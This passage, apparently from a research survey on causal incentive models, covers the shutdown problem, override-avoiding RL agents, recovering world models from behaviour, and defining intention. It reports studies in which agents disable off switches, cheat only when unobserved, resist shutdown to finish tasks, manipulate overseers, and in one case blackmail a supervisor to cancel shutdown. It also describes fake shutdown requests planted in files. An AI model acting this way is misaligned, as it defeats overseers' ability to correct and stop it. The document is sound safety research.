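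Soares and colleagues show that this creates new problems. An agent writing software for construction machinery would not give up even a little utility to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. The agent may also arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose it will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches the coin. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation then raises its expected utility after a press to 10 as well.

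### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, express the problem as a SCIM that contains the causal path

$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U.$$

In his thesis, Carey calls such a model a *shutdown game*. The agent's first decision, $D_1$, may influence whether a human overseer requests shutdown ($H = 0$). The agent then decides how to respond ($D_2$), which affects whether it and any agents it has created shut down ($S = 0$). The response and the shutdown are separate nodes because an agent that agrees to stop may have left copies of itself running. $U$ is the human's utility, which is 0 for a neutral outcome.

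Three conditions make the agent safe to shut down:

- **Obedience.** A request always leads to shutdown: $P(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever it would be better on average, given what the human observes ($\mathbf{pa}^H$). That is, $H = 0$ whenever $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathbf{pa}^H]$.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than neutral on average: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

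Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility is then at least 0. Whenever stopping would be better, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So $\mathbb{E}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$, and caution ensures that the right-hand side is at least 0.

The following example shows what goes wrong when one condition fails. Suppose a system, if left running, yields $+1$ with probability 0.9 and causes harm valued at $-20$ with probability 0.1, while stopping it yields 0.

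| Case | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold, and the overseer always notices harm coming | $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.9$ |
| The agent ignores requests | $0.9 \cdot 1 - 0.1 \cdot 20 = -1.1$ |
| The overseer notices only half the time | $0.9 \cdot 1 - 0.05 \cdot 20 = -0.1$ |
| The agent has made itself so indispensable that stopping it costs 10 | $0.9 \cdot 1 - 0.1 \cdot 10 = -0.1$ |

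The overseer who notices half the time loses on average even though the agent obeys every instruction. Under the formal definition, this overseer's mistake is to let the system run when there is no warning. Without a warning, the chance of harm is still $0.05/0.95$, or about 5%, so continuing has an expected utility of about $-0.11$. A vigilant overseer with such poor information would stop the system every time and get 0. If the overseer noticed 60% of the time, letting the system run without a warning would be worthwhile, and the average utility would be $+0.1$. Vigilance therefore doesn't require perfect information, but the overseer has to know how reliable the information is.

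Obedience is stricter than a response incentive, since an agent could respond to every request by doing the opposite. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what the user wants, and then does the opposite of the request. This chatbot shuts down exactly when it should, which they call *shutdown alignment*. Together with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees an expected utility of at least 0. But if the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, this chatbot would be worse than one that had shut down. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance remains at least as good as shutdown when people's values and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

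Even an agent that meets all three conditions may manipulate people in other ways. For example, it might cure cancer and also manipulate its overseer into giving it more computing power. If the overall result is good, a vigilant overseer need not stop it.

### Which algorithms meet the conditions?

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the conditional expectations in utility indifference with interventions. The agent maximises

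$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H = 0)],$$

where $R^N$ rewards the normal task and $R^S$ penalises failing to shut down. It is a path-specific objective that gives no credit for influencing the request. In the coin example, an intervention that keeps the button unpressed doesn't change how the coin lands, so the arm adds nothing. The second term also gives the agent a reason to build machinery that stops on command.

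Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) instead has the agent learn and maximise the human's utility. Carey and Everitt compare the three methods and add a fourth, in which the agent maximises reward subject to the three conditions.

| Method | Obedience | Vigilance and caution |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | only for requests that actually occur, and only if the agent's earlier actions leave it able to stop | not ensured |
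| Causal indifference | ensured if some policy is obedient and the penalty is large enough | not ensured |
| CIRL | not ensured | not ensured |
| Constrained optimisation | ensured if some policy meets all three conditions | ensured if some policy meets all three conditions |

Neither indifference method rewards the agent for influencing the shutdown request, but the agent may still influence it as a side effect. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the action that manipulates the overseer also earns extra reward. Under both methods, the agent chooses that action, the overseer sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown, and the human's expected utility is $-\frac{1}{4}$.

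CIRL can go wrong if the agent misunderstands the human. In another example, an operator wants one of three options and reports which one. The agent can manipulate the operator and then correct for how it expects the manipulation to distort the report. If the agent is right about how the operator reacts, expected utility is above $\frac{2}{3}$, but if it is wrong, expected utility is $-\frac{2}{3}$. Obeying the operator without manipulation gives $\frac{2}{3}$ in both cases.

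Constrained optimisation avoids these failures, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true utility function. A designer who knew it could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

### Learning when people override actions

An overseer can sometimes stop an agent without its cooperation by replacing its action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether the agent learns to avoid such overrides depends on the learning algorithm. The paper extends the Markov decision process with a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent actually performs action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$.

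*Q-learning* estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state. After an action earns reward $R$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. This assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, so the prospect of an override doesn't lower the estimate.

*SARSA* uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. Empirical SARSA uses the action the agent actually performs, so states in which people intervene get lower values and the agent learns to avoid them. Virtual SARSA uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy and ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to the values that would be correct without overrides, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. *Evolution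 strategies* search for whole policies with high total reward, so they account for all the effects of overrides.

In the main experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. Honest work earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, which gave the agent a reward of $-3$. In two further experiments, the agent moved around a grid. In one, it could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made many of its later moves random.

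| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | cheats | tries to cheat | no | yes |
| Virtual SARSA | real | cheats | tries to cheat | no | yes |
| Empirical SARSA | simulated | cheats | would cheat | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | real | works honestly | cheats | yes | no |

The evolution strategy earned the most because it learned to behave well only in the simulation. Q-learning and virtual SARSA kept getting caught. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

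The whisky results show a drawback of ignoring overrides. Q-learning and virtual SARSA treated the random moves as overrides too, so they didn't learn to avoid damaging themselves. A designer can sometimes fix this by treating the damage as part of the environment. These algorithms also have no reason to keep the off switch working or to tell the overseer when to use it.

### Vigilance when the system knows more

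Carey and Everitt leave open how to ensure vigilance. They suggest having AI advisers debate a plan, training the agent to explain its consequences, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. But their guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1, and they expect some existing methods not to achieve this.

A weaker standard may be enough when the possible harm is limited. In the numerical example, the overseer breaks even by noticing 55% of harmful cases, but would have to notice 95.5% if the harm were 200 instead of 20. An AI that controls what the overseer sees can also reduce the share of harmful cases the overseer notices without the overseer knowing, so vigilance depends partly on getting honest answers from a better-informed system.

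*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and co-authors that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, the agent may know that the human is about to stop something useful by mistake.

Later proposals have made more progress on the shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that can convert any goal into one that meets four of Soares and colleagues' five requirements, and an extension addresses the fifth, which concerns new agents. But none of the five requires an agent to tell people what they need to know to press the button at the right time.

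It is also unclear what counts as shutting down. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and would achieve little if the system had passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt think the system should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly, which may require it to keep running for a while.

### Tests on language models

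Most recent tests measure something close to obedience. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. They measured how often a model got around the shutdown and kept answering. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the task involved no serious harm and most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

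Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with a stricter measure, which counted the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time without advance instructions and 84% when told beforehand to allow shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths problems, the model complied in all 1,000 trials, even when they said they would wipe and replace it. They concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive.

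A commenter replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the instrumental reasoning that worries safety researchers, and that explicit instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. The framework supports the first point. If shutdown prevents a model from finishing a task its objective rewards, the model can have an instrumental control incentive on shutdown without valuing its own survival.

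Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the formal definition in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work, which amounts to the intervention $do(H = 0)$, and gave models a tool for checking who had sent each request. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, non-compliance was 0.8% and 3.6% on two benchmarks and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on one benchmark. Some models verified a request and still carried on, often to finish their work. The benchmark trials didn't execute the models' commands, so they measured the decision to comply ($D_2$) rather than actual shutdown ($S$).

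Without the checking tool, non-compliance on the benchmark where Qwen did worst rose from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely resisted genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A high compliance rate may therefore mean that a model stops whether or not the request is genuine.

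Other tests concern behaviour outside Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. Their $S$ covers an agent and its subagents, so an agent could meet the definition while preventing people from stopping an independent system. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history.

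A 2025 experiment by Lynch and co-authors, which Thorstad also discusses, comes closest to testing vigilance. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat was an attempt to influence $H$ through $D_1$, but the supervisor was fictional, so the experiment provides no evidence of how often real overseers would give in.

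## Recovering an agent's causal model from its behaviour

An agent that hasn't learned that pressing its shutdown button cuts its power has no reason to guard the button, whatever its designer's diagram shows. Designers take the agent's knowledge for granted when they draw an ordinary diagram, and engineers can't find out what a large neural network has learned about its users or overseers by reading its code.

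Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that the agent's choices could supply this information. Each shows that an agent can't do well across a wide enough range of situations unless its policy encodes a model of its environment. One theorem varies the environment and the other varies the goal. Both proofs include a procedure for extracting the model.

People often cite an earlier theorem, published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, as showing that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. But the theorem establishes only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state, a description that also fits a controller that does the same thing in every state.

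### Agents that adapt when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, represent an agent's ability to adapt with a *policy oracle*, a device that later work on honesty also uses. It maps each change $\sigma$ in the environment to the policy the agent would then follow:

$$\Pi : \sigma \mapsto \pi_\sigma(d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

The agent's *regret* is the gap between the best achievable expected utility in the changed environment and the expected utility the agent achieves there. An oracle is $\delta$-optimal if the regret is never more than $\delta$. The oracle gives only the resulting policy, so the agent could have reached it by reasoning, retraining or any other means.

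The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing the value or adding a constant to it. The oracle also covers random mixtures of these interventions and cases where some of the agent's inputs are hidden.

For optimal agents ($\delta = 0$), Richens and Everitt prove that the oracle determines the causal graph over all variables upstream of the utility, together with their probabilities. This includes causal relations between variables the agent never observes. The experimenter only has to observe the agent's decision under each intervention, whereas mapping a causal system usually requires measuring the responses of many variables.

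The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a medical AI decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases, $X$ and $Y$, and can't observe which. In patients without $X$, pain relief is worth 2 if they have $Y$ and $-1$ if they don't. Withholding it is always worth 0. The experimenter knows these values but not how common $Y$ is.

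If the experimenter cures everyone of $X$, and a proportion $p$ of patients then have $Y$, treating is worth $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average. If the experimenter cures both diseases, treating is worth $-1$. Now let each patient have only $X$ cured with probability $q$, and both diseases cured otherwise. Treating is worth

$$q(3p-1) - (1-q) = 3pq - 1.$$

An optimal AI treats when this is positive, so it switches from withholding to treating at $q = 1/(3p)$. If it switches at $q = \frac{2}{3}$, then $p = 0.5$. The experimenter then repeats the procedure, this time giving every patient $X$ instead of curing it. If the proportion with $Y$ differs, $X$ affects $Y$. For larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards through their causes.

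An imperfect AI may switch too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.1 in this example, the switch could come anywhere from $q = 0.6$ to $q = 0.73$, which would put the estimate of $p$ anywhere from 0.45 to 0.56. Richens and Everitt prove that, for a small regret bound $\delta$, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$. The procedure may then miss weak causal links, but it doesn't add links that aren't there.

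They also tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. When the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the procedure still found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can compute good policies for all these changes, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses this principle to build a planner that tracks both the state of the world and which change has probably occurred.

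### What the theorem assumes

The agent's decision must not influence the utility through any other variable in the environment. This condition holds for a classifier, whose label doesn't alter the image, but it rules out most reinforcement learning and the recommender, which affects clicks by influencing opinions. Richens and Everitt imposed it mainly to simplify the proofs and expected to be able to drop it. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to such cases in a paper whose title ends "even under mediation", cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*.

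The best policy must also depend on the environment, since an agent that can always do the same thing has nothing to learn. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies without changing its average. An agent that maximises average utility would never react to that variable, so its decisions couldn't reveal it.

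The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables it can't see. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that handle fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal structure, but they don't prove how much.

The result assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This assumption strengthens the result, because adapting to an unannounced change is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge. It also suggests an easy way to build an oracle, by describing each change to the agent and recording what it would do. This works only if the agent responds to the description as it would to the change itself.

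The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce such a model. Suppose the training data show how often a disease and a symptom occur together but are equally consistent with either one causing the other. More data of the same kind won't settle which causes which. Unless some further assumption settles it, no training method can guarantee an agent that adapts well to every change in either variable.

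### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The model to recover is the *transition function* $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

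A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its *depth*. A goal may also let the agent choose between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, could carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent is competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if its chance of success on every goal of depth $n$ or less is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance.

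Let $p$ be the true probability of some transition. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of $p$ whose error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)} \cdot p(1-p)}.$$

The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model if that rate holds for deep enough goals.

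To extract the model, the analyst offers the agent a bet. Suppose an action in some state succeeds with probability 0.7, and the analyst doesn't know this. The goal is to try the action ten times and get either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. The agent has to commit itself in advance, by opening with one action for "at most $k$" and a different one for "more than $k$". An agent that knows the odds picks the likelier outcome:

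| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

The agent switches at $k = 7$, which suggests a probability of roughly 0.7. The analyst needs to see only the first action for each $k$ and doesn't have to wait for the ten tries.

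The published algorithm subtracts 0.5 before dividing, so it returns $(7 - 0.5)/10 = 0.65$, whereas the proof of the bound above uses $7/10 = 0.70$. A goal with ten tries has depth 21, counting one step for the opening action and two for each try. At that depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 for a perfect agent. With 100 tries, the agent would switch at 70, the two estimates would be 0.695 and 0.70, and the bound on the error would fall to 0.046.

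The agent doesn't have to be very good for this to work. In the ten-try example, any agent with a failure rate below 38% must still switch at 7, because switching at any other point would mean taking a worse bet than its failure rate allows. At a failure rate of 50%, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, ten tries will most likely produce none, so even a perfect agent always bets on "at most 0" and the analyst records a probability of zero. The best bet doesn't change until there are 69 tries, which requires goals of depth 139. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited depth or some failures need not learn about unlikely transitions, though these may be the ones that matter most to an analyst worried about rare disasters.

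An agent that cares only about the next step provably need not encode any transition probabilities. It has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely that result is. If all actions have the same effects, it doesn't even need to know which action is best. An analyst therefore can't count on recovering transition probabilities from the behaviour of such an agent, although shortening an agent's horizon is one way to make it safer.

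### Extracting a model in practice

The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount. They extracted the models with a simpler algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the example above, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.028, slightly more than three failures in a row (0.027) but less than two (0.09). From the agent's choices, this algorithm would produce an estimate of 0.72.

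The average error in the recovered probabilities fell with more training and deeper goals:

| Training steps | Error at depth setting 10 | Error at 50 | Error at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The last column probably reflects the limits of what the agents learned more than any weakness of the algorithm. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If each combination has five equally likely outcomes, the frequencies observed in 100 tries will typically differ from the true probabilities by about 0.03.

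Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any agent. The extraction still worked because the agents performed well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents also tend to do well on most tasks and very badly on a few.

However, the agents in the experiment had explicit models, which they used to calculate their choices. The algorithm received only the choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether a model can be recovered from behaviour. It provides no evidence about whether the same method would work on a neural network trained without an explicit model.

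### A transition function is not a causal diagram

The model in the 2025 theorem contains less than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts what follows each action, but it doesn't show which of several simultaneous changes caused the others. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

In the earlier pair of models, a political post always made the user angry and always got two clicks, but anger contributed to the clicks in only one of them. If anger and clicks belong to the same time step, the two models have the same transition function. An agent could then pursue any goal in that environment without representing whether anger contributes to clicks, and an analyst who extracted the agent's model couldn't tell whether the agent had an instrumental control incentive on anger. To find out, the analyst would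 need to see how the agent adapts when someone changes how anger arises or what it affects.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers agents that choose deterministically and fully observe their environment. Several researchers have since relaxed these conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a version for agents that randomise, provided the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that answers each bet by tossing a coin between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" always achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. Below the limit, the bound is looser than in the deterministic case, but the error shrinks with depth at the same rate.

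Cifuentes also shows that less versatile agents reveal the transition function, even deterministic ones that can choose between just two strings of goals, such as a run of successes and a run of failures. The error then shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

The theorem holds even if the agent can't see anything. Cifuentes explains that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states of the world and have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can act at random until it happens to pass through the right state often enough, and it may achieve a goal without ever finding out. It only needs to know which bet has better odds. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that always received the same observation could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. A penalty for slowness might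 also make the theorem false.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav aim for a more natural target, a model that predicts the agent's observations. Their proof requires an environment that can be reset so that the agent faces the same history repeatedly. Approximate resets add a small, bounded error.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent must encode a predictive model if it has low average regret, rather than low worst-case regret, across a suitable range of tasks. This is closer to what happened in the experiment with 20 states. When the agent sees only part of its environment, it also needs something like a memory of what it has reason to believe about the rest. As in the earlier proof, the argument treats predictions as bets. An agent that rarely bets on the wrong outcome must distinguish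 the situations in which different outcomes are likely.

### What behaviour in one setting leaves open

An analyst more often has records of a system in a single environment and wants to predict its behaviour in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much can be inferred from such records. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that it is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment the records come from.

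One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything anyone has observed, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. They disagree about the new patients:

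| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, either model | 40% | 60% | treatment 1 |
| With second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | treatment 1 |
| With second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | treatment 0 |

The models can differ because unobserved traits, such as fitness, may affect both blood pressure and the response to treatment. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally good may not respond like patients whose blood pressure is good because of a drug. The AI could hold either model, and we can't tell which from any record of its past prescriptions and their results.

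Behaviour does sometimes narrow the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the data rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they rule out all but one. They derive an exact condition for each. In the example, observers can rule out treatment 0 if

$$P_1(\text{good pressure, works}) + P_0(\text{good pressure, fails}) > 1,$$

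where the subscripts show which treatment the patients received. The left-hand side is only $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. If the success rates among patients with good blood pressure stayed the same but more than two thirds of patients had it, the sum would exceed 1 and the AI's choice would be predictable. Prediction is therefore safest when the new setting resembles something common in the old one.

This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem. The oracle in their theorem already includes what the AI does when everyone has good blood pressure, which the hospital doesn't know. An analyst can recover the full causal model only by seeing how the agent responds to many changes, so recovering the model can't replace testing the agent under those changes. Bellot and colleagues add that an analyst can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

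### Could a recovered model make systems safer?

Richens and colleagues argue that recovering a causal model from an agent's behaviour could help with safety. Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the world, for example to check an agent's plan before it acts. But agents trained without explicit models may become capable in domains that nobody can model. The theorem offers a way to get a model from the agent itself, since a sufficiently capable agent must encode one, and the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

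Carey objects that real agents are not fully general and that their knowledge is hard to read. The work on average regret partly answers the first objection. But an agent can perform well on average without knowing about rare transitions, and the theorems don't identify which parts of such an agent's model are reliable.

The second objection still applies, even though the algorithms return probabilities for states that the analyst has named. The analyst has to supply the list of states, which grows quickly with the number of variables. A world with only 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states and about a trillion possible transitions for each action, and the analyst would have to place a series of bets on each transition. Richens and colleagues leave scalable algorithms to future work. If the agent divides up the world in ways the analyst hasn't thought of, the recovered model will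 leave those distinctions out.

It is also hard to know when the theorem applies. The failure rate is measured against the best possible policy, which can't be calculated without the transition function, and an analyst who already has that function doesn't need to extract it. In an unfamiliar domain, the analyst can count how often the agent succeeds but can't tell how much better a perfect agent would do.

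Richens and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this comparison by assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, including its mistakes. This version may be more useful for incentive analysis, because an agent's mistaken beliefs also shape what it does. But it presupposes that the agent has a model, acts consistently with it, and is trying to win the bets it is offered. An agent with other aims could choose its opening actions to mislead the analyst, and it would lose nothing by doing so because the analyst looks only at those actions.

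The theorem shows that someone could calculate the transition function from the policy, but it leaves open whether the agent consults anything like that function when planning. Interpretability researchers instead look for a model in the network's internal activity. This can reveal knowledge that an agent fails to act on, which the behavioural method would miss. But researchers could also wrongly conclude that the agent uses the model they find. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a map from a language model's activity, yet altering that activity didn't change the language model's moves.

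The theorems give firmer support to the warning that designers can't count on an agent staying ignorant of how people calculate its reward or decide to shut it down. If those processes affect its utility, an agent that performs well however they change must encode how they work. Designers who want that kind of robustness therefore have to remove the agent's incentive to exploit the knowledge.

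## Defining and testing intention, deception and honesty

A system with an instrumental control incentive on a variable could gain by influencing it, but does not necessarily act for that reason. In the earlier numerical example, one recommender had a control incentive on its users' opinions even though it showed neutral posts and did not change those opinions. Judgements about manipulation and blame usually depend on the reason for an action, so researchers have used SCIMs to define intention as well.

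### Goals and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a test in which an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been certain to produce the outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even if Bob foresaw it.

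The formal version builds on a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $\mathbf{Y}$ a set of variables. The agent intends to influence $\mathbf{Y}$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set passes the same test. The right-hand side is the expected utility of following $\hat\pi$ while $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the values it would have had under $\pi$.

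In the first version of the recommender example, the recommender chose the polarising post, which got 0.6 clicks. If users were certain to become polarised anyway, the neutral post would get $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$ and the recommender would switch to it, so it intends to polarise them. In the version where opinions matter less, the recommender chose the neutral post, which got 0.3 clicks. If opinions were certain to stay neutral, the polarising post would get only 0.2, so the recommender would still choose the neutral post because users like it better. It therefore doesn't intend to keep their opinions neutral.

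The test uses sets of variables because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but would keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. She intends all three benefits but doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the set passes the test without it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also defined what it means to intend a particular *outcome* of a variable. The agent must intend to influence the variable, and the outcome must be possible and the best one for the agent. Ward and colleagues show that this definition gives the wrong result for a video app whose best outcome is a user who falls asleep with the app running. The app can't make anyone fall asleep, yet under the 2018 definition this is the only outcome it intends. Ward and colleagues instead apply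 the test separately to different settings of the model's random terms, so the app intends the user to watch only in settings where its choice of video makes a difference.

In this definition, the SCIM represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Suppose a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

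Some legal definitions of intention are broader than the one Ward and colleagues use. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money may count as intending the passengers' deaths, because those deaths are an almost certain side effect. Ward and colleagues leave out this *indirect* intention, so showing that a system didn't intend a harm in their sense doesn't settle who is to blame for it.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so you can't tell from the graph alone whether a recommender polarises users on purpose or does not polarise them.

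### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, which doesn't require knowing what the system values. The tester makes an outcome certain, and if the system's policy changes in response, the system intended that outcome. They prove that this agrees with the first definition when the system responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only if it gains from the change.

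They first applied the definition to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept going to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running right. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

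Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4 by changing its prompts. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 answered that the user should call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user medical help.

In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana. It didn't stop if the user had mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and then moved on. It therefore intended the user to say "monkey" as an intermediate step, as well as "banana".

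These are single conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 behaves this way. The test can also give misleading results. In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives.

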